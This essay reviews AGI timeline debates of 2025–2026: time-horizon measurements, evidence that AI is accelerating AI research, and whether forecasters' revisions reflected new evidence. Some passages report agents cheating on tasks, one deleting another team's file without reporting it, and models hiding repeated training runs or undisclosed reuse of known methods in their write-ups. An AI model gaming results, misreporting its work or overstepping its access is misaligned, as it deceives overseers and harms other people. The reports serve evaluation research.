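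*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with an estimate of the best models' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. The estimate, extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, was 26.7 hours on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

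The size of the gap depends on the 80% threshold, which is hard to meet in real work because some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, or impossible without information the agent doesn't have. Naam considers this objection. If one task in ten is like that, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap is much smaller at a 50% threshold. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon. That ratio is three in Ord's model and was four to six on METR's tasks.

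A ratio that large means that success at OpenAI depended more on the kind of task than on its length, as the difference between training-run checks and complex programming also suggests. This finding supports part of Karpathy's case. An agent may handle many two-hour tasks and still botch enough ten-minute ones that somebody has to check them all. The slow growth that Naam found would be a more serious problem for short timelines, but the data cover only a few months, and employees may have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

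Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of general ability. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Agents that cheat

An agent may also appear to succeed when it hasn't. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. Getting a good score without doing the work is often called reward hacking. It is worse for an employer than an ordinary failure because nobody knows there is anything to fix.

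On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how often this happens, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its test puts an agent in 25 scenarios with ordinary goals and counts the runs in which it cheats. In one of them, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was using and then finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the scenarios and gives most of these results:

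| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't distinguish it from several models ranked near it. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, and they show that current training methods don't inevitably produce cheating. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

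Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many tasks. An agent that did 25 tasks a week and cheated on each with a probability of 4.1% would cheat at least once in 65% of weeks. At 0.8%, it would do so in 18% of weeks. These are not forecasts for a real workplace, since most office tasks probably offer less temptation than Gray Swan's scenarios. But they show why an employer might want a tenfold cut in the failure rate of an agent that already behaves well more than 95% of the time.

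### The forecasts about using a computer

Douglas forecast that agents would do nearly a junior engineer's day of work by May 2026. By METR's measure, this came true about three months early, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The forecast holds up less well if the standard is 80% success. Assuming the usual gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, Opus 4.6 would have met that standard only on tasks of two or three hours.

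Douglas and Bricken's expectations for computer use by the end of 2026 are harder to judge, because the answer depends heavily on what counts as "reliable". Agents did become much better at using computers. On OSWorld, where Operator's model had scored 38.1%, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The newer score was on a corrected version of the test and was slightly above the human score on the original. The score nearly doubled in 14 months, which is faster than one would expect from Patel's argument that a lack of data would make progress slow.

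But an agent that fails a quarter of the time on tasks that mostly take a few minutes isn't what an employer would call reliable. Some of those failures probably come from confusing tasks, since people failed just as often. Epoch AI's November trial is closer to what Douglas and Patel were arguing about, and even the best models fell short in it. With less than a month of 2026 left, Patel's bet against reliable computer use looks better than the forecast it opposed, although his reasons for it look worse.

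His 2028 bet on a small business's taxes is still open. He allowed a competent manager a week for the job, which is at most 40 hours of work. If tax work were like METR's programming tasks, Ord's formula would give Claude Opus 4.6 a 10% chance of finishing it. An agent would need a half-life of 124 hours to succeed 80% of the time, about 3.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's half-life. Counting from February 2026, agents would reach 124 hours in the spring of 2027 if the half-life doubled every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubled every seven.

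Tax work is unlikely to be that easy. METR has found similar exponential trends outside programming but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon for office work is a tenth of their horizon for programming, the dates move to spring 2028 and the beginning of 2030. Patel's even odds look reasonable given that range.

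The calculation leaves out some of what makes taxes difficult. An agent that collects invoices has to read emails and web pages written by strangers, any of which could contain hidden instructions. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting such attacks in Gray Swan's tests, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. If an agent invented a deduction, the business owner would also have trouble noticing it before the tax authority did. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which an agent handled a real company's tax return from tracking down missing receipts to submitting the return.

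## Whether AI research can be automated before these gaps close

An agent that nobody would trust with a company's taxes might still be very useful for AI research. If agents could take over that research, they might work out how to make models learn on the job, and the gaps Patel and Karpathy described in 2025 would then delay AGI much less than either expected. Kokotajlo argued this in June 2025. Patel rejected the argument in December 2025 but changed his mind eleven months later.

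### From most of a decade to 2030

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thought automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. In June 2025 he had given only even odds that AI would learn an ordinary office job, an easier milestone, by 2032.

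AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade him. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, and that autumn an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models with knowledge of so many fields never connected ideas from them to make discoveries, but models were now doing so routinely in mathematics.

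Ord had pointed out that AI was automating proof, which is only part of mathematics, and that there was very little evidence that models could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that models had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he thought AI research needed it even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settling a random conjecture matters mainly if it leads to new theory. AI companies want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't much care why it works.

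His example was the transformer. Douglas had told him that researchers could have invented it two years before the 2017 paper that introduced it, because many already knew that attention helped a network pass information across long sequences and made training easier to parallelize. On this account, the discovery took persistence and a willingness to combine known ideas, the strengths that models have shown in mathematics.

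The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, and the result doesn't depend on luck. Testing a training method takes experiments that use a lot of computation and whose results vary from run to run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI research has plenty of measurable targets, as Patel claimed, but its measurements are slower, noisier and easier to game than proof checks.

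### What Patel didn't change his mind about

One reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and wasn't seeing anything like this. In his replies to objections on 24 November, Patel said he had himself spent a year and a half arguing that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and he still thought models were worse than people at almost everything.

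So Patel kept his 2025 diagnosis but dropped the conclusion he had drawn from it. He no longer thought a model had to be able to learn his editor's job before it could start very rapid progress. It only had to be good at AI research, where companies can measure many of the results.

Patel argued that an AI that was good only at research would lead to one that was good at everything, because methods of learning are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them for many other kinds of work. GPT-6 is narrow by human standards but does basically everything better than GPT-3. Patel expected automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated those two models. He thought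 AI would be capable in the general way that people are within a year of something like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 didn't produce a model that could do the editor's job. Another advance of the same size might not close that gap either, unless it included a better way of learning from experience. Ordinary progress may be narrowing the gap, since the newest models improved almost as much as people did over ten plays of a board game. But Patel's conclusion depends on automated researchers finding what human researchers haven't, and general improvements in models don't guarantee that.

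### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

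METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

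The finding surprised even some people with short timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic was using internally.

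Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

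A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI was speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The calculation has two steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
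2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of the amount of work, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work.

Cotra's own range was four to nine, but Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup, though METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge such speedups. The next table applies the same two steps to other estimates of the overall pace, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. Its last row treats GPT-3 to GPT-6 as six years of progress.

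| Overall pace, compared with before | Source of the figure | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Amount of research work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | The lowest of METR's alternative estimates | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 6 times | Patel's forecast of six years' progress in one | 11 times | 121 times |

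If the true figure is 1.4, AI has roughly tripled what researchers can do, which good coding agents might achieve. Patel's forecast requires forty times that much. Companies could supply that much work only by running huge numbers of AI researchers that rarely had to wait for a person.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's own figures show how far it was from automating its AI research in summer 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and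 sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. It graded the work on a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Claude also did the grading. One copy investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the level. A lenient grader could inflate the 26%, but leniency alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

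Even if the figure is accurate, people still do most of the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the staff would finish everything in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35 times. A tenfold speedup would also require the other 74% to go 7.4 times faster. If even a tenth of the work got no faster, the total speedup could never exceed ten times, however good AI became at the rest. Cotra's estimate therefore looks high for the summer, unless the work that AI barely touches takes up very little of researchers' time.

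OpenAI published similar figures that month. It said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Patel noted that the heaviest tenth of users among the researchers went from about $1,000 worth of agent use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen reports that some were spending as much as $23,000 a day by November.

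Spending on agents reflects how much researchers value them, but it doesn't measure how much agents speed up research. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

This evidence shows that an agent can speed up AI research without learning the way an employee does, because a researcher can supply the context and catch mistakes while the agent writes code and runs experiments. It doesn't show that agents could continue the work without the researcher.

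### Agents without a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether agents could make a discovery alone. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were asked to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization, a method people had recently published that neither model had seen. This method trains a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes, so the experiment was a small test of whether AI could invent a better way for AI to learn.

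On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower. Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Even that small gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and Fable 5 described some of the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. A company that used these agents would need a person to check every claim, which would take away much of the time saved.

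Newer models had probably read about the human method in training, so the experiment could no longer test whether they would have invented it. They still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing ideas as well as inventing them. The experiment used only one human discovery. Owen and Bye also stressed that the latest models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

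Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less precise goals. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write its own paper, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's work. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge it better than ordinary conference reviewers, who often disagree with one another.

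They rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agent had done all the engineering without help, and it started with ideas much like the authors'. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both runs it dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although it finished early, with more than half its model budget unspent.

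The agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Asawa and colleagues similarly saw agents keep mistaken conclusions after feedback showed they were wrong. A competent researcher would have learned from a week of rejections, so at least some of the gap that Patel described in 2025 exists in AI research too.

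The authors knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a very small sample. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers can choose a promising question, let agents do weeks of engineering and throw away the bad results, which could double the pace of progress even if no agent could finish a good project alone. METR also had information about unreleased models, while Kirgis and colleagues tested models that newer ones had overtaken by December. But the findings have different implications for timelines. If people still have to supply the judgement, their time will limit the speedup. In a September 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*,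 John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the work gets held up wherever the model has worse judgement or can't check itself.

### Who chooses the target?

Cindy Wu made a related objection to Patel's essay on X. An AI can improve a score only after someone has decided what to score. Wu thought most of the work of building AGI was turning vague goals into measures that models can't game.

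Patel replied that researchers already have good measures of general ability. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which has guided pretraining from the start. He also suggested measuring how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how quickly it could work out general relativity after reading only texts written before 1700. A real advance in learning should improve many of these scores at once, so it would be easy to notice.

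Wu has a good case on continual learning. Benchmarks such as *Continual Learning Bench* already measure how much agents gain from experience, so automated researchers would have a target. But those tests cover tens of problems, and an agent that scores well might not keep learning over six months with one employer. Epoch AI's experiment also supports Wu, because both models raised their scores without improving their methods. And when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, so for now people have to choose the targets.

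Wu also argued that good measures depend on good data, which someone has to create. Patel answered that public pretraining data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so he thought AI could do it too. But his evidence covers only pretraining. If he was right in his debate with Greenblatt that models' programming skill comes largely from human experts, automated researchers would still need experts for many kinds of work.

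### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Two weeks after his essay, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had much longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel summarised their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

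They disagreed mostly about whether AI could keep improving itself with roughly the same chips and outside data. In what they called a software-only singularity, better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, and efficiency multiplies many times before the loop runs out. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he didn't think the evidence justified more.

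Kokotajlo thought that AI companies were close to automating all of their research and were slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027, unless something slowed them down substantially. In August, one of his forecasts had put even the automated coder, an easier milestone, in about May 2028. He expected the slow learning of current models to "melt away" once research accelerated, leaving AI that learned quickly from all kinds of experience. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was nearly as worried. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

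METR's assessment is better evidence that the loop has started than that it will last. Erdil can accept that AI doubled the pace of research in a year when Anthropic was also adding chips, and still doubt that the pace would keep rising without more chips. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raised a similar doubt in the September debate. He said much depends on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are fairly close, even millions of AI researchers would soon run out of large improvements to find. If the pace kept climbing while computing power grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view. Levelling off at two or three times the old rate would favour Erdil's.

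Impressive new abilities alone would not settle the matter, because Erdil expects them too. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Full automation of AI research in 2027 would be much better evidence for Kokotajlo's view. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance and someone with Erdil's views gives it 10%. If it happened, a neutral observer should multiply the odds in favour of Kokotajlo's view by 5.5. If it did not, the observer should only double the odds in favour of Erdil's, because Kokotajlo had given that result a 45% chance.

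## Were the 2025 arguments new evidence or older views restated?

In arguing for later AGI dates in 2025, Patel, Karpathy and Sutton mostly restated views that they or others had held for years. The forecasters who published probabilities did respond to new evidence, but hardly any of it was about learning on the job. By the end of 2027, there should be far more evidence, enough to largely settle Kokotajlo's disagreement with Erdil.

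### A test for new evidence

A move to a later date rests on new evidence if it meets three conditions:

1. The person had already given a dated estimate.
2. The person then gave a later estimate for the same milestone.
3. In between, something happened that was less likely if timelines were short than if they were long.

New evidence clearly moved Lifland's forecast in the other direction, toward earlier AGI. According to AI Futures Project, his median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to about 2050 by July 2022, because models had done far better than he expected on MATH and MMLU, two widely used tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Those scores would have surprised someone who expected AGI in the 2030s much less than someone who expected it in 2060.

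A view can fail the test and still be right, and the test doesn't account for new reasoning. The benchmarks-and-gaps argument helped move Kokotajlo's forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. It gave him no new information about what models could do, but it added up delays he hadn't counted before, which can be a good reason to change a forecast.

### Why the absence of continual learning proved so little

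Suppose that short timelines mean AGI by the end of 2029 and long timelines mean anything later. In mid-2025, models still did not learn on the job. Give that fact a probability of 0.90 if timelines are short and 0.98 if they are long. Someone who started with even odds should then give short timelines a probability of:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 48%

This fact is evidence for long timelines, but it lowers the forecast by only two percentage points. Lowering it from 50% to 25% would take about 13 independent observations of the same strength, and repeated monthly observations of the same gap are not independent.

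The figures are invented, but 0.90 is reasonable because people with short timelines had not expected continual learning by then. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, introduces only a makeshift version, and not until January 2027. Kokotajlo called this first version "janky" in his reply to Patel. In the scenario, the leading model of early 2026 also fails at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before, and is compared to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. Both sides had therefore predicted the faults that Patel and Karpathy described.

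The arrival of continual learning would have been much stronger evidence than its absence. On the same figures, it had a 10% chance of appearing by mid-2025 under short timelines and a 2% chance under long ones, so its appearance would have raised a 50% credence in short timelines to 83%. Its absence will also count for more as time passes. The probability that models still can't learn on the job in mid-2028 might be 30% under short timelines and 85% under long ones, in which case their failure to do so by then would lower a 50% credence to 26%. Anyone who expected AGI by the end of 2026 should have started to doubt that forecast sooner.

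### Observations that could separate short from long timelines

Greenblatt's revision in August 2025 rested on stronger evidence, because a burst of progress he had thought plausible had not happened. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, which lowered the odds from 0.33 to 0.18. In effect, he treated what he had seen as roughly half as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. Evidence of that strength would move someone from 50% to 35%.

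In Redwood Research's post, he also saw a reasonable case that the same months should have raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by 2033, because METR's trend in time horizons had become easier to trust. A steady trend is evidence against a stall as well as a sudden leap. But he thought the missing burst of progress outweighed this.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 over the course of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) separated the new technical results behind this change from long-standing worries that became more prominent late in the year. He put continual learning among the long-standing worries.

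One of the new results was that reasoning models generalised less than many people had expected. RL on maths and programming made them much better at those subjects, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timelines, because he had seen that kind of generalisation as one route to very rapid progress.

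Another argument was that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them work longer on each question, and the world didn't have enough chips to keep multiplying that time.

Both results meet the third condition, since rapid progress was more likely if the gains spread widely and stayed cheap. But by July 2026 Wiblin had partly withdrawn the second result, because Redwood Research had found that completing METR's tasks with AI still cost only around 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer. He thought the size of the spillover from RL was still unknown, at least outside the AI companies.

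Companies' product choices were weaker evidence for later timelines. In April 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters doubted that many AI companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use. That October, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) cited OpenAI's video app and shopping features as light evidence for the forecasters' later dates. By August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were using about three days of agent work for every human workday, so a company could evidently sell consumer products and also speed up its research.

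### Where the three arguments came from

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in a small neural network. They trained it on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to do the first.

By 2025 models had become good enough for their lack of continual learning to matter to ordinary users. Hardly anyone minded that GPT-2 couldn't remember an editor's preferences. Patel vividly described the problems this gap caused him over a hundred hours with his podcast tools, but he didn't identify a new obstacle.

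Complaints about slow learning are almost as familiar. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, starting with its need for huge amounts of data. A year later, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of its prior knowledge and experience. On this definition, a developer can make a system skilled at a task through enough practice without making it more intelligent. Sutskever made much the same point with his story about the student who practises for 10,000 hours. Yann LeCun asked in a 2022 paper how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, an example that Patel used four years later.

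Patel had known this argument since at least 2023. The Skeptic in Patel's essay from that year complained that a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model can't absorb the idea from a single copy of Copernicus's work. In June 2024 Patel interviewed Chollet and argued with him in favour of scaling.

Chollet had also published a test of his idea, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. Language models did badly on it for years, but in December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computation. So the argument from slow learning lost one of its best pieces of evidence just before 2025 began. Ord did add something new later in 2025, when he calculated how little information RL provides.

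LeCun made the compounding-error argument in talks in 2023, but about tokens instead of steps. He assumed each token had a fixed chance of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, and said the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

2025 added a good deal of new evidence on reliability. METR and Ord replaced LeCun's assumed error rate with measurements, which confirmed that agents failed more often on longer tasks. But time horizons kept doubling without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary, so the best new evidence weakened his conclusion.

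Repetition may have made all three arguments seem newer than they were. Wiblin later wrote that a series of Patel's interviews that autumn had dominated discussion inside the industry. Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever appeared in successive months. Listeners who had never heard these views learned something, but experts who repeat long-held opinions are not adding new observations about models.

### Six people

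The next table applies the test to the main estimates from 2025. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, it uses the revisions most clearly linked to events outside their own forecasting models.

| Person | Earlier position | Position in 2025 | New observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 60% for AGI by 2040 (book published March 2025) | Even odds by 2032 on learning a job like a person (June) | Podcast tools that he rated 5/10 | Mostly an older view |
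| Karpathy | About ten years for agents (2023) | About ten years for agents (October) | Coding agents that were little help with nanochat | Older view restated |
| Sutton | AI should learn continually from experience (2022 and before) | The same (September) | Loss of plasticity in deep networks (2024) | Older view restated |
| Sutskever | Superintelligence could arrive this decade (2023) | 5 to 20 years for a human-like learner (November) | High test scores with little economic effect | Unclear |
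| Kokotajlo | AGI in 2028 (April) | AGI at the end of 2029 (August) | Slightly slower progress than he expected | Partly new evidence |
| Lifland | AGI in 2031 (April) | AGI in 2033 (July) | A trial in which AI slowed programmers down | Partly new evidence |

Patel could fairly say that his experience was evidence, because 5/10 performance on such simple tasks would be a little surprising if AGI were two years away. But he gave no earlier date for the same milestone, so readers can't tell how much the experience changed his view.

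The reversal Patel announced in November 2026 is a much clearer case of new evidence. Since his December 2025 estimate, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and METR had found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress. Both developments were less likely if timelines were long.

Karpathy's experience with nanochat supports his case more than the table suggests. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company has an internal model by late 2025 that is great at helping with AI research. Karpathy, an expert, found the best public agents of little use for writing a small language model, which was at least mild evidence that the real world was behind the scenario. But his estimate of ten years was the same before and after he wrote nanochat.

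He then saw stronger evidence in the opposite direction. According to The Decoder (2026), he concluded that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, but he doesn't appear to have changed his estimate after that either. If neither experience changed it, the estimate probably reflects his general sense of how long technology takes more than anything agents did in 2025.

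Sutton was arguing about how to build intelligence, so a test based on dates hardly applies to him. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), he and two colleagues had already proposed agents that learn at every moment, with no separate training periods. The 2024 experiments on loss of plasticity, which he worked on, were new evidence that standard networks are poorly suited to learning indefinitely. They are weaker evidence against short timelines, because systems retrained weekly may never have this problem.

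Sutskever may have moved his timeline later. His 2025 range begins in late 2030, which leaves almost no room for the arrival "this decade" that he called possible in 2023. The mismatch between test scores and economic effect is also real, and people with short timelines need to explain it. But his 2023 statement wasn't a median, and his 2025 forecast was for a different kind of system. He had also told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, so at least part of the change in his views came before 2025.

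FutureSearch quotes Kokotajlo as attributing his August revision to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". Only the second reason is an observation, and a critic could dispute it because time horizons were growing faster in 2025 than before. Progress was slow only relative to Kokotajlo's expectations, but that is the right comparison for his own forecast.

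The trial that influenced Lifland is the best piece of new evidence in the table. It contradicted what the programmers believed, and it was directly relevant to how much AI was speeding up AI research. But it can't explain his whole two-year revision, because METR published it on 10 July and, according to FutureSearch, his median was already roughly 2032 on 28 June. About half of the revision therefore came before the trial was published, while Lifland was correcting errors in his forecasting model.

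### When an old argument should count for more

An argument can gain weight without changing if new evidence supports it. Patel (2025) used this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* to defend moving the goalposts for AGI. Gemini 3, Google's leading model at the time, could not automate half of knowledge work, but he would have been certain that it could if someone had shown it to him in 2020. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

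Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 25% chance that most jobs require an important ability that tests don't measure, such as learning on the job. By 2025 models have excellent scores and little effect on most workplaces. Give that combination a probability of 0.7 if the ability is missing and 0.2 if it isn't:

(0.25 × 0.7) ÷ (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 54%

The best defence of what Patel wrote in 2025, and a good one, is that something important is now more than twice as likely to be missing, even though nobody has produced a new argument.

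The result depends on how quickly businesses would adopt a model that lacked nothing. If adoption usually takes years, the combination is unsurprising whether or not the model lacks something. If the probability of seeing it with a model that lacks nothing is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the result falls from 54% to 32%. Patel therefore had to reject slow adoption as an explanation. He borrowed a reply from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately and AGI should be able to do the same. That reply works for AGI, but businesses might still need years to reorganise around a very useful system that falls short of it.

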